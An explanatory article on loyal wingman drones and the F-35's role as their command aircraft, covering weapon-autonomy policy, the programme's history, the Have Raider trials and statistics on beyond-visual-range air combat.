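# Loyal wingman drones and the F-35 as their airborne command aircraft

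## What is a loyal wingman, and what does the fighter leading it do?

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed combat jet that flies with a crewed fighter and carries out tasks that the fighter's pilot assigns. The US military calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, and uses the same name for the programmes that buy them. The Air Force wants these drones to enlarge its fighter fleet and protect its pilots at a lower cost than buying more crewed jets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). Australia, China, Russia, Turkey and several European countries have similar projects. The wider term "crewed-uncrewed teaming", which older texts call "manned-unmanned teaming" or MUM-T, covers any operation in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft share tasks.

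### From human wingman to drone

Fighter pilots have protected one another since the First World War. In August 1915 the German pilot Oswald Boelcke shot down a French aeroplane that was chasing his comrade Max Immelmann, and a wingman's job is still roughly the same. Wingmen fly to one side of the leader and slightly behind, watch the sky that the leader cannot see, and bring a second set of weapons. Colonel Robert Smith, describing wingmen in the Korean War, pointed out that they had to look forward to avoid losing the leader but back to warn of an attack. They were to stay with the leader even if that meant giving up an easy kill.

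When the wingman is a drone, the leader no longer has to keep it close and can send it tens of kilometres ahead, into places where a commander would hesitate to send a pilot. Air Force officials have estimated that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. If that holds, a commander can accept losing some of them. Such aircraft are called "attritable", meaning that they are cheap enough to risk but are meant to return and fly again.

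The leader also loses a human wingman's judgment. A human wingman who has trained with the leader for months can make sense of a vague instruction or notice that the plan no longer fits the situation, while a drone can act only on its software's interpretation of the order. If their radios fail, two human pilots can still see each other and follow the plan they agreed on the ground, but the leader cannot redirect an out-of-sight drone without the radio.

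### Remote control, delegated control and independence

The word "drone" covers three kinds of aircraft that people often confuse. A pilot in a ground station flies a remotely piloted drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, over a radio or satellite link. Software flies a loyal wingman and works out how to carry out a person's orders. An independent combat drone would also find and attack targets that no person had picked.

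The legal distinction between a loyal wingman and an independent drone depends on who selects the target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous system attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that its operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a model of aircraft. A drone that attacks "those four jets" on a pilot's order is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same drone ordered to "attack any jet of that type in this area" is autonomous, even if the pilot can call it off.

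An aircraft can therefore fly itself for an entire mission and still count as a semi-autonomous weapon. A drone's category also depends more on its orders and software settings than on its airframe, so an update could move it from one category to another. Anderson (2025), in *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, describes a spectrum that runs from a loyal wingman working closely with another fighter to an aircraft that receives only occasional instructions from a person.

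American policy does not forbid drones that attack independently. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Pentagon has no general requirement for a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although many officials and commentators believe it does. Its directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires an extra review by senior officials for most autonomous weapons. The CCA programme has a stricter principle, that a person decides on every weapon release, but the Air Force could revise it.

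### Stealth and the fighter generations

Stealth refers to design measures that make an aircraft harder to detect, mainly a shape and coatings that return little radar energy to the sender. Radar can still detect a stealthy aircraft, but later and at shorter range. The crew can lose this advantage by switching on a radar or radio whose signals the enemy can detect.

People informally sort jet fighters into generations by design, though they disagree about the boundaries. The American fourth-generation types are the F-15 and F-16, which entered service in the 1970s with powerful engines, tight turning and good radar, but without stealth shaping. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026), the fifth generation, which in American service means the F-22 and F-35, differs by its stealth, electronic warfare equipment and improved avionics. China's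 J-20 is also fifth-generation. Sixth-generation fighters are still in development; the American one is Boeing's F-47, which the Air Force intends to operate alongside CCAs. A fighter's generation says little about its age, since older designs can still be in production. For example, the Air Force has asked for money to buy 24 new F-15EXs in fiscal 2027, which have modern radar in a fourth-generation airframe.

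The F-35 is a single-engine, single-seat jet built for both ground attack and air combat. The first fighter that the Air Force will equip to lead CCAs, the "threshold platform", is the F-22, not the F-35. An F-22 pilot directed a CCA in flight in October 2026, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*.

### An invented sortie

The following fight is fiction. The distances are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the story describes no real mission.

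An F-35 pilot has orders to keep enemy fighters away from a tanker, an aircraft that refuels other jets in the air. Two drones, a scout and a shooter, join her from another airfield. The scout carries sensors and a jammer, and the shooter carries missiles.

The pilot tells both drones to guard a block of sky ahead of her, and two kinds of software carry out the order. Flight autonomy keeps each drone safely in the air and steers it to its destination. Mission autonomy turns "screen this area" into tactics, such as how far apart to fly and where to point the sensors. The U.S. Air Force buys the two separately. When it awarded production contracts for its first CCAs in June 2026, it also set up a competition among six vendors for the mission-autonomy software.

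Pilots have already given orders at this level of detail in tests. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes an F-22 pilot directing an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone that stands in for a CCA, to manoeuvre, change its route, fly a combat air patrol (a repeating pattern that guards a piece of sky) and carry out simulated engagements. The orders travel over a data link, a radio connection that carries tracks, messages and commands between aircraft. The pilot's equipment can be quite simple. In a test that General Atomics described in May 2026, a pilot in a parked F-35 used a tablet to send commands to an airborne Avenger (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*).

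*Detecting.* The scout, flying 60 kilometres ahead, detects four approaching aircraft 150 kilometres from the F-35. The pilot has kept her own radar off to avoid revealing her position. The scout sends back its readings, and the F-35's computers merge them with signals picked up by its own receivers. This process, called sensor fusion, gives her one track for each aircraft instead of several partial reports. She now has situational awareness, meaning she knows where the relevant aircraft are and what they are doing. She is also acting as a command node, gathering information from other aircraft and assigning them tasks.

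*Deciding.* Before the four tracks become targets, the pilot, perhaps with help from controllers elsewhere, has to establish that the aircraft are hostile and that her rules of engagement allow an attack. She then selects the two leading jets and assigns them to the shooter. All of this happens beyond visual range (BVR), so none of the pilots can see the others' aircraft.

A loyal wingman's software may plan an approach, fly it and release missiles, but the U.S. Air Force promises that a human operator will always make the decision to fire. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a 2026 test in which a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) launched a real missile at a target that existed only in software. In that announcement, the service promises that a CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons", while General Dale White, who oversees the programme,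 says that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The statements are compatible if the pilot decides first and the machine handles the later steps, including the exact moment of launch. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows this, but leaves open practical questions such as how much time a pilot may allow between approval and launch.

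Meanwhile, the enemy pilots have found the scout and shot at it. It jams their radars and turns away, but a missile destroys it. The two surviving enemy jets could now fly on until they are within sight of the F-35, which would lead to a dogfight (close combat in which aircraft manoeuvre against each other), but in this story they turn for home.

Parts of the sequence have real counterparts. Anderson sketches nearly the same division of work for attacks on ground defences, with a reconnaissance drone that finds the target and alerts a fighter pilot, who then tasks an armed drone nearby. In January, NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aircraft development command, described a trial in which a simulated F/A-18 fighter acted as mission leader and ordered real BQM-177A drones in flight to defend patrol areas. When simulated enemy aircraft moved towards those areas, the drones responded without a person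 steering them. The trial tested the software's response to an order, but because the leader was simulated, it did not test a pilot under pressure.

### When the link fails

How a loyal wingman responds to losing its radio link depends on when the link fails. If the enemy jams it while the drones are on patrol and the pilot has not yet selected a target, a loyal wingman could follow the routine that many remotely piloted aircraft have long used, which is to return to base or make an emergency landing, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* notes. With better autonomy it could also keep patrolling, but it could not attack targets that appeared after the link failed without becoming an autonomous weapon as the Pentagon defines the term.

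The hard case is losing the link after the pilot has assigned the two jets but before the shooter has launched. If the drone carried on, it would be following her last decision, but she might have changed her mind since, for example because one of the jets turned out to be friendly. The Pentagon directive requires a weapon system to finish an engagement within a time and area that match the operator's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask for more input. The drone cannot ask with the link down, so it would need limits that the pilot had set earlier, such as "these two aircraft, in this area, within the next two minutes". Some weapons can already continue after losing contact. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that dives into its target and explodes, could pursue a selected target without a data connection, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous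 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The drone matters much less once the missiles are in the air, because a modern radar-guided missile such as the American AIM-120 switches on its own small radar for the last part of its flight and steers itself to the target. Air forces have used such missiles for decades, and they count as semi-autonomous under the directive if the operator has chosen the target.

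If the link fails, the F-35 pilot also loses her forward sensor. She can still use her own radar, but that may expose her, and she may need her own missiles if the drone assigned to shoot has returned to base.

### The jobs proposed for the drones

The sortie used the drones in most of the roles air forces plan for them. As a forward sensor, a drone searches for the enemy from closer than the crewed fighter's pilot wants to go, and it can use its radar while the fighter keeps its own off. As a missile carrier, it adds to the few weapons a stealth fighter can hold in its internal bays, since missiles hung under the wings would make the fighter easier to detect on radar. As a jammer, it drowns out enemy radars and radios or feeds them false signals, a role called electronic attack.

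The decoy's job is to be shot at, or to look worth shooting at. General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2023 that with enough aircraft in the sky, an enemy has to ask of each one "is that something that I have to use some munitions on" (quoted in an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's CCA briefing). Drones that aren't dedicated decoys can have the same effect. The scout in the story drew two or three missiles away from the F-35 just by being there.

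One aircraft could combine several of these jobs, though every added sensor or weapon raises its price and makes a commander less willing to lose it. The Air Force also lists attacks on ground targets among the possible missions. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicts that an F-35 with two CCAs carrying missiles and decoys would probably shoot down more aircraft than an F-35 alone. That seems likely, since three aircraft ought to do better than one, but a more useful test would compare the group with whatever else the same money would buy.

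### Two claims to keep apart

People who favour these teams usually claim both that drones are worth adding to fighters and that the main job of a fighter such as the F-35 then becomes sensing and command, with dogfighting secondary. Either claim could be true without the other. An air force might find the drones valuable but direct them from a command centre on the ground or from a large radar aircraft, an option that the CSIS analysts take seriously for some missions. An F-35 might be worth having as a sensor and command node for other crewed jets, ships and missile batteries even if it never leads a drone.

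## Where did the idea come from, and was the F-35 designed to lead drones?

The Pentagon did not design the F-35 to lead drones. In the 1990s the American services asked for an affordable, stealthy strike fighter (a jet that mainly attacks ground targets) that could exchange information with other forces. Officers and officials later began calling it a sensor and command aircraft, some before any squadron was ready to fly it in combat. The plan to give it uncrewed companions came separately, from the Air Force's thinking about the future of its drones.

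### What the services asked for

The F-35 began as the Joint Strike Fighter, or JSF. In September 1993 the Secretary of Defense, Les Aspin, announced that he would cancel a planned Navy attack aircraft and a planned Air Force fighter because the country could not afford both. A joint programme replaced them the following January. In *The Joint Strike Fighter Program* (1997), the programme's director, Steidle, explained what each service wanted. The Navy wanted a strike fighter that could survive the first day of a war. The Marines wanted a jet that could take off from a short runway and land vertically. The Air Force wanted a multirole aircraft, "primary air-to-ground", to replace the F-16 and the A-10 and to complement the F-22.

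Price mattered as much as performance, so the programme office used simulated campaigns to judge whether each capability was worth the money. The planners chose speed and manoeuvrability comparable to those of the F-16 and F/A-18, reasoning that this was enough to fight and survive against future aircraft and ground defences, and that more would quickly raise the cost. When the programme reached its development phase, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Strike Fighter for the Future* described the Air Force version in the same terms, with a top speed of about Mach 1.8 and the ability to turn at nine times the force of gravity. The services therefore kept close combat among the F-35's abilities without making it the aircraft's speciality.

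The first round of requirements, in 1995, dealt with what shapes an airframe, such as stealth, speed, payload and range. Interest in information came with the second round, which added target acquisition, situational awareness and the ability to "pass/receive timely information". That last item also appears in *The Affordable Solution*, a briefing by Kenne, a later director of the programme.

Steidle's office compared twelve combinations of on-board and off-board sensors in a simulator to find out how useful outside information was. Data from other aircraft could help detect targets, the computers could fuse it with the jet's own tracks, and pilots attacked targets more safely with it. The office also estimated that outside data could cut the cost of each aircraft's avionics by up to 20 per cent. Steidle called these results preliminary and added that the JSF would still need its own sensors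 to hit most of its expected targets.

The 20 per cent saving suggests that the planners expected large surveillance aircraft to do some of the sensing, so that each JSF could carry cheaper equipment. The fighter would also pass information on, but in this study it mainly received information from the network. The later accounts instead describe the F-35 as the supplier of information.

These accounts of the programme barely mention drones. The programme's diagram of its simulated battlefield shows one beside a radar aircraft and a cruise missile, but neither Steidle's nor Kenne's list of required characteristics includes directing other aircraft. Both lists are public summaries of a longer requirement, so the full document could still mention it, but the summaries would be unlikely to omit a central purpose of the aircraft. The services signed the final joint requirement on 13 March 2000,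 and the programme's slides for the NDIA (2011), an association of American defence companies, still described the Air Force's version as a mainly air-to-ground fighter to replace the F-16 and A-10.

Sensor fusion, however, was part of the plan from the start. Lockheed Martin (2000), then competing with Boeing for the contract, advertised a design that combined the aircraft's own data with data from elsewhere to find targets. Aviation Today's *JSF Integrated Avionics Par Excellence* (2003) quotes a Lockheed director promising software that would make the right course of action "inherently obvious to the pilot". It also reports that the programme had listed fusion as a risk serious enough for senior officials to track.

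F-35s send one another their tracks over a dedicated link, the Multifunction Advanced Data Link, and a jet that receives a neighbour's track has to work out whether it already has that aircraft on its own display. If it fails to recognise a duplicate, the pilot sees two enemies where there is one. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development and Verification*, an account by the jet's engineers, ranks the volume of shared data among the largest challenges of the fusion design. The engineers spent the last few software versions of the development phase trying to clear the resulting clutter from the display.

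A command node gathers information, shares it and assigns tasks. The F-35 was therefore designed to do the gathering and sharing, but not to assign tasks beyond the orders that any flight leader gives to the other pilots in a formation.

### From strike fighter to "sensor node"

In 2009, Lieutenant General David Deptula, then in charge of the Air Force's intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, was already describing the F-35 as a different kind of aircraft from older fighters. On 23 July he presented the service's long-term drone plan to reporters and discussed whether a drone might one day succeed the F-22 and F-35. He said that depended on the definition of a fighter. Old terms kept people thinking in the past, he said, and an F-22 or F-35 "does not perform the same functions as a P-51 did", referring to an American fighter of the Second World War. According to Air & Space Forces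 Magazine's summary, he saw the newer jets as "flying sensor platforms" that could enter defended airspace, bring out information and still strike.

The magazine also described the F-35 as "yet-to-field", so Deptula could point to what the F-22 was doing but could only forecast what the F-35 would do.

*The Next Phase of Air Power* (Laird, 2014), a pair of interviews by a defence analyst who shared the enthusiasm, gives the fullest early version of the argument. In it, General Michael Hostage, then head of Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's fighters for war, talked about a "combat cloud". As in cloud computing, aircraft, ships and ground units would pool their data so that one could find a target and another attack it. Hostage wanted the F-22 and F-35 to be "the core nodes" of this network, with older fighters extending its reach and adding missiles. The supporting aircraft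 he had in mind were therefore mostly crewed jets that the Air Force already owned.

In the same article, Deptula, by then retired from the Air Force, told Laird that F-22s and F-35s "are flying sensor nodes that also have the capability to employ weapons". He expected that in many cases commanders would value them more for collecting information in defended airspace and sending it back than for their weapons. He also suggested that the F-35 deserved several prefixes besides the F for fighter, including those for attack, bomber and electronic warfare aircraft. But he said that the cloud needed communications an enemy could not jam or break into, and that the services were not yet organised to build it.

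Neither man could draw on experience of the F-35 in combat, since the Marine Corps declared the first squadron ready only in July 2015. Their descriptions are better read as proposals for using an aircraft about to enter service, from people who wanted the Air Force to have many of them. Deptula was dean of the Mitchell Institute, which belongs to the Air Force Association, a group that supports the service in public debate.

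Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017, gave the idea a catchy name when he called the F-35 a "BN-35", for battle network. The Air Force had wanted the aircraft to replace the F-16, but at a Mitchell Institute event Work told its critics to stop thinking of it as merely a new fighter for that role. He said it was "not a fighter" and called it "a sensor computer node" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-35 More Than Just a Fighter*).

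Work praised how the F-35 takes in data from its sensors and the network, processes it and shows the pilot what matters, so that the pilot decides faster and better than an opponent. These reasons had little to do with giving orders to other aircraft. He made the same point in talks in 2015 and 2016, according to one listener's notes in The Dupuy Institute's *The F-35 Is Not A Fighter*. The node he described was primarily a well-informed pilot and secondarily a source of information for everyone else.

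The new name also mattered to an argument about the number of jets. *Someone Besides USAF Finally Said It*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported Work's view that budget cuts had fallen hardest on the Air Force and that the Pentagon had convinced itself this was acceptable because the F-22 and F-35 were so capable. If a jet improves every other aircraft, ship and missile battery on its network, counting jets understates what the force can do. That is a fair point about sharing information, but the F-35 is still a fighter, since it carries missiles and bombs and the services buy it to use them.

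### Where the drones came in

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, dated 18 May 2009, which Deptula presented that year, already used the term "loyal wingman" for an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one and works with it. The planners contrasted it with a swarm, in which a single operator monitors a group of drones that divide the work among themselves.

The planners thought a loyal wingman could scout, attack ground targets and air defences, fight other aircraft, command very small drones, or serve as a weapons "mule" that carries extra missiles for others to use. They expected it to defend itself well enough to survive against fairly strong defences, and they imagined large versions that would follow a crewed transport in a line. Later programmes kept the scouting and mule roles. The expectation of survival has changed most, because commanders now want aircraft they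 can accept losing.

The first aircraft that would have had some of these abilities was a medium-sized successor to the MQ-9 Reaper. At that stage the Air Force expected crews in ground stations to fly it, with software handling more of the routine flying. The drone would have accompanied fighters, but their pilots would not necessarily have controlled it.

The F-35 enters the plan in the slides for the July briefing, *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047* (Deptula, 2009), which matched crewed aircraft with the drones that would fly with them. The F-35 would attack ground targets with the MQ-X, the planned successor to the Reaper. The F-22 would take the same drone into air combat and missile defence, and the B-2 bomber would have a larger companion. This division follows what the services had bought each jet for. It also anticipates the present programme, in which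 the Air Force is buying drones first for air combat, with the F-22 as their threshold platform. The pairings and missions were not yet firm. A few months earlier, FlightGlobal's *US Air Force to outline unmanned air system doctrine to 2047* had reported that the MQ-X would join both the F-22 and the F-35 in attacking air defences.

Little of this entered service in the next few years. The MQ-X never went into production, and the F-35 was late. In February 2014, the month Laird published his interviews, the U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), the successor to the 2009 plan, still called for developing better teaming between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

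### The Third Offset

The money and attention came from a change in Pentagon strategy. In American defence planning, an "offset" counters an opponent's strengths with better technology and new ways of fighting instead of matching its tanks and aircraft one for one. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, identified two earlier offsets. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet army's advantage in numbers and geography. This strategy stopped being believable once the Soviet Union had a comparable nuclear arsenal, because using such weapons might have led to a general nuclear war. In 1973 the Pentagon began looking for an alternative, and it found one in conventional weapons guided accurately enough to do much of what battlefield nuclear weapons were meant to do.

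By 2014 Russia and China were building their own guided weapons. They had also invested in cyberattack, jamming and anti-satellite weapons to disable the networks that American forces depend on, Work explained in an interview with NDU Press (2017). Together these threats could keep American forces out of a region or make it dangerous to operate there. The Third Offset was the Pentagon's search for an answer, mainly through artificial intelligence and autonomy. In December 2015 Work said he expected the next budget to put roughly $12 billion to $15 billion into wargames, experiments and demonstrations.

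He described five kinds of technology, two of which later accounts of the F-35 confuse. These are "human-machine collaboration", in which computers help a person decide, and "human-machine combat teaming", in which a person works alongside uncrewed systems. Work's example of the first was the F-35's helmet, which shows the pilot a view assembled from sensors all around the aircraft. His examples of the second were an Army attack helicopter that operates with a Gray Eagle drone and a Navy patrol aircraft that operates with a Triton. So at the end of 2015, the Pentagon's leading advocate of the "BN-35" was presenting the jet as a machine that helps its own pilot, and was using other aircraft as his examples of teaming with drones.

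On 30 March 2016, Work told a *Washington Post* forum that the Air Force had a concept called Loyal Wingman, in which "you take an F-16, make it totally unmanned" and pair it with an F-35, which he again called a "battle network node". He expected to see such wingmen in the air before driverless convoys on the ground. Pellerin (2016) reported the speech for the Pentagon's news service in *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War*, including Work's promise not to give machines the decision to kill.

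The modern account comes together here, with the F-35 at the centre of a network that includes a drone beside it. A weakness that critics still point to was also visible. Work admitted in his December speech that many people inside the Defense Department doubted that it could build such a network and protect it from attack. He believed that careful design and defences that learn would be enough, but offered no test results to support this. If the doubters were right, the plan would depend on connections between aircraft that Russia and China had spent heavily to break.

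### The 2016 request and the Have Raider flights

The Air Force Research Laboratory had asked companies for ideas earlier that month. Dillow (2016), in *The Pentagon Wants Autonomous Fighter Jets to Join the F-35 in Combat*, quoted the main condition, which was that the drone had to handle routine flying by itself, "untethered from a ground station", without constant direction from the pilot in the lead aircraft. The laboratory planned a formal programme for 2018 and flight demonstrations up to 2022.

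Both parts of that condition changed the 2009 concept. Without a ground station, the drone no longer needed a ground crew or a long radio or satellite link, which an enemy might jam. Ruling out full-time direction protected the pilot in the lead aircraft, who cannot steer a second jet while flying the first. The pilot would direct the drone only occasionally, which is still the basis of a loyal wingman. The Air Force already had pilotless F-16s, retired jets that Boeing had converted into targets for missile practice, but those were remotely controlled. The laboratory wanted an aircraft that could take a cue and work out the flying for itself.

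Lockheed Martin's development division, the Skunk Works, began testing the loyal wingman idea with the Air Force Research Laboratory in two trials called Have Raider. An experimental F-16 acted as the drone in both.

The first trial, in 2015, focused on controlling the aircraft. The F-16 flew itself in formation with a lead aircraft, broke off to carry out a ground-attack mission, then rejoined the leader. Lockheed's automatic collision-avoidance system kept the two aircraft safely apart. Lockheed Martin (2017), the company's announcement of the second trial, reports these results.

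The second experiment lasted two weeks at Edwards Air Force Base in California and made the mission less predictable. The software had to plan a strike on ground targets based on its assigned priorities and the available aircraft. It then had to adjust the plan as threats changed and cope with equipment failures, departures from the route and lost communications. The engineers also tested a common software standard, Open Mission Systems, which allows the Air Force to add components from different companies without rebuilding the whole system. The Air Force has kept this approach since the F-16 experiments and now buys the autonomy software for its CCAs separately from the aircraft.

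Lockheed reported that the trial met its objectives, and the laboratory's engineers agreed. The company published no failure rates and did not say how many missions the F-16 flew, so the trials are good evidence that the software could do these things but weak evidence of how reliably it did them. They also covered only part of a loyal wingman's job, because the missions were strikes on ground targets, which move slowly compared with enemy fighters. Lockheed did not name the type of lead aircraft, and the results do not cover an F-35 pilot directing the drone from the cockpit. The laboratory continued its work on autonomy in a later project, Skyborg.

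### The Mitchell Institute's case

By 2018 the main argument for teaming had become the shortage of aircraft. *Manned-Unmanned Aircraft Teaming*, a Mitchell Institute paper (Birkey, Deptula and Stutzriem, 2018), argued that the Air Force had too few bombers and fighters to do what the country expected of it. With about 185 F-22s and 20 B-2s, the paper warned, commanders might have to give up one crisis to deal with another if those in Syria and Ukraine worsened at the same time.

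Birkey and colleagues proposed starting with aircraft the Air Force already had. Many retired F-16s were in storage, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed robotic controls that could let one take off, fly and land without a pilot. Converting them would add aircraft without worsening the pilot shortage, and an F-16 could keep up with the crewed jets it accompanied. Pilots could try out tactics with the converted jets, and what they learned would shape later purpose-built drones. Birkey and colleagues wanted more than simple remote control. Their drones would have to act on their own when an enemy jammed the radio or satellite navigation, and would exchange data directly with the crewed aircraft faster than people can talk.

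The paper insists that the Air Force should keep buying the F-35, along with the new B-21 bomber, and describes cheaper uncrewed aircraft as a complement to a small number of expensive ones. Deptula's name on the paper also links it to the speeches of 2009 and 2014. Some of the same people supported both the idea of the F-35 as a node and the idea of the drone as its wingman, so the agreement between the two ideas is weaker evidence than it would be if they had come from independent analysts.

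The numbers argument is stronger than the conversion plan, which was supposed to need little new investment because the government had already paid for the airframes. An old F-16 without a pilot still needs fuel, engines, mechanics and a runway. It also lacks the stealth shaping that a scout, unlike a decoy, needs to get close to the enemy unnoticed. The Air Force eventually chose new designs, smaller than an F-16, for its first CCAs.

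## Has long-range combat made the dogfight obsolete?

Long-range combat has made the dogfight rare, but the evidence does not show that it is obsolete. Since the 1970s fighter pilots have won most of their victories with missiles, and since about 1990 they have often fired before they could see the target. This record is the best support for officials such as Deptula and Work, who called the F-35 a sensor node before it had fought. But most of the recent victories went to air forces with better radars, longer-range missiles and a radar aircraft tracking the whole battle, so it is hard to tell how much each advantage contributed.

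### Fifty years of air victories

The main statistical study is *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015), published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. Stillion, a former U.S. Air Force navigator, collected more than 1,450 victories that pilots had claimed over fixed-wing aircraft since 1965. He took them mainly from the Air Combat Information Group's databases and checked them against official records where he could.

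Pilots claim more victories than they win, usually in good faith. In May 1940 British pilots claimed 499 German aircraft, but German records show 299 lost to the British and French combined. Stillion thinks the true number of victories in his database is probably less than half the number claimed. He argues that the mix of weapons still shows how air combat changed, which holds if pilots overclaimed about equally with every weapon. He does not test this assumption, but the mix changed so much that uneven overclaiming is unlikely to explain it.

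In the 1967 Six-Day War, Israeli pilots credited 62 of their 66 victories to guns. In the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, they credited 83 to guns and 79 to missiles. From then until 2013, the database holds 498 victory claims from all countries, 440 by missile and 30 by gun. In most of the other 28, the aircraft flew into the ground while manoeuvring. A combat jet last shot down another with a gun in May 1988, when an Iranian F-4 hit an Iraqi Su-22.

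These figures show the decline of the gun more clearly than the decline of the dogfight, because many of the 440 claims involved short-range, heat-seeking missiles. Pilots had to launch the early versions from behind the target, often after a turning fight. The improved Sidewinder that American and British pilots used in the 1980s could attack from any direction, but pilots still usually fired it at aircraft within sight. Stillion finds that most victories came from beyond visual range (BVR) only in the last two decades of the data.

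### Seeing first

Stillion argues that the pilot who notices the other first has always had the advantage in air combat. Gerd Barkhorn, a German pilot with 302 victories in the Second World War, estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of his victims did not know he was there. The U.S. Air Force studied 112 engagements from the Vietnam War and found that 80 per cent of the crews shot down had been unaware of the attack. Many of the most successful pilots avoided dogfights, because a pilot who concentrates on one opponent loses track of the others.

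For about fifty years fighter pilots relied mainly on their eyes to find other aircraft, and eyes are poorly suited to the task. A pilot with no hint of where to look is unlikely to notice a fighter more than about 2 nautical miles (4 kilometres) away. Sharp vision covers a cone only about 2 degrees wide, so a patch of sky 90 degrees across and 20 degrees high contains 450 places to look. To see a fighter 7 nautical miles away, the pilot has to be looking at the right one. At 2 nautical miles peripheral vision helps, and the chance of spotting the fighter with each glance rises to about one in five.

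The best fighter radars of the mid-1960s could detect an aircraft at about 15 nautical miles, and those of the early 1990s could detect even a low-flying one at 40 or more. But American pilots in Vietnam rarely took advantage of their radar's range, because they could not tell whose aircraft they had detected. Fighters carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment that replies to a coded radio signal, but an aircraft that does not reply may be either an enemy or a friend with a broken set. With a few North Vietnamese jets among hundreds of American ones, an aircraft that did not reply was probably American. Crews usually flew close enough to identify the other aircraft by sight, and Stillion counts only two confirmed beyond-visual-range (BVR) victories in the war.

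### The Gulf War of 1991

Air forces had a better way to identify enemy aircraft by 1991, when American and allied pilots shot down 33 Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft and lost one F/A-18 to an Iraqi fighter. The E-3, a radar aircraft carrying 13 to 19 controllers and other specialists, could watch Iraqi jets take off from about three-quarters of the country's airbases. Its crew knew these jets were hostile because of where they had taken off, and the rules allowed pilots to attack anything the controllers declared hostile. Without that declaration, pilots needed two independent forms of identification, and only the F-15C had the equipment to provide both by itself.

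Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones was still a problem in the 1991 Gulf War. On the fourth day the coalition flew almost 800 combat sorties over Iraq and the Iraqis flew 25. If identification friend or foe (IFF) sets worked 95 per cent of the time, they would have failed on about 40 coalition sorties, more than the number of Iraqi sorties. Yet coalition pilots shot down none of their own aircraft.

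In 27 of the 33 victories, a radar aircraft gave the pilots target information before their own radars had detected anything. On average, the radar aircraft crews detected the Iraqis about 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres) from the coalition fighters. In the BVR engagements, the pilots' own radars detected them at 42 nautical miles on average, and the pilots fired at 10.

Mark Fox, a Navy pilot on his way to bomb an airfield on the first day, had much less notice. A radar aircraft's crew warned him of two MiG-21s 15 nautical miles away. The MiGs were flying faster than sound and the two groups were closing at 1,200 knots, which left 45 seconds before they met. Within 20 seconds Fox and another pilot had each shot one down. The Iraqis' speed did not help them, because Fox had been told where to look and had a missile he could fire head-on.

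Fewer than half of the coalition's air-to-air victories in the 1991 Gulf War, 16 of 33, were beyond visual range, although people often cite the war as the end of the dogfight. Stillion counts thirteen within visual range, and the pilots had to manoeuvre hard to get into a firing position in only four of those. So coalition pilots often came within sight of the enemy, but by then they had usually already gained the advantage.

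### Why speed and agility may cost too much

Speed used to help fighter pilots get from the point where they were noticed to the point where they could fire. Radar and long-range missiles have made that distance much longer, while fighters have hardly become faster in fifty years. Stillion then asks what designers give up for speed and agility.

A supersonic aircraft needs a slender body, short swept wings and a powerful engine, while an aircraft that has to fly far on little fuel needs long, narrow wings. The more powerful engine also burns more fuel, and carrying that fuel takes a bigger airframe, which needs an even more powerful engine. A supersonic aircraft therefore ends up larger and more expensive than a subsonic one with the same range and payload.

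Speed also makes an aircraft easier to detect by its heat. At high altitude, a jet's front edges are about −29°C at Mach 0.8 and about 83°C at Mach 1.8. A supersonic jet creates a cone of hot, compressed air far larger than the aircraft. Stillion calculates that an infrared sensor would detect an aircraft at Mach 1.8 from about three times as far away as one at Mach 0.8. The faster jet covers the distance sooner, but its opponent would still have about 40 per cent more warning time.

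Agility also has drawbacks. An airframe built to turn at nine times the force of gravity has to be three times as strong as one built for three, which makes it heavier and more expensive. The large vertical tails that help a fighter manoeuvre also make it easier to detect on radar from the side.

Agility is less of an advantage in a close fight than it used to be. A pilot with a modern helmet sight can aim a missile by looking at the target, even one behind the aircraft, and the missile turns to reach it. If both pilots can do this, both may fire and be killed. Stillion expects roughly one loss for each victory and concludes that capable air forces will try to avoid such fights. But a weaker air force might welcome them, because losing one cheap fighter for each F-35 would be a much better exchange than it could expect at long range.

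Stillion accepts that speed gives a missile more range and helps a pilot get away after firing. But he told an audience, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that "everything has to earn its way onto the airplane".

### A large aircraft leading drones

Stillion's fourth chapter describes a stealthy, subsonic jet the size of a bomber, without most of the features of a fighter. It has a human crew, large sensors and 24 missiles that can reach about 170 nautical miles (315 kilometres). Several stealthy drones fly ahead of it, each carrying sensors and a few smaller missiles, and the crew coordinates them over data links.

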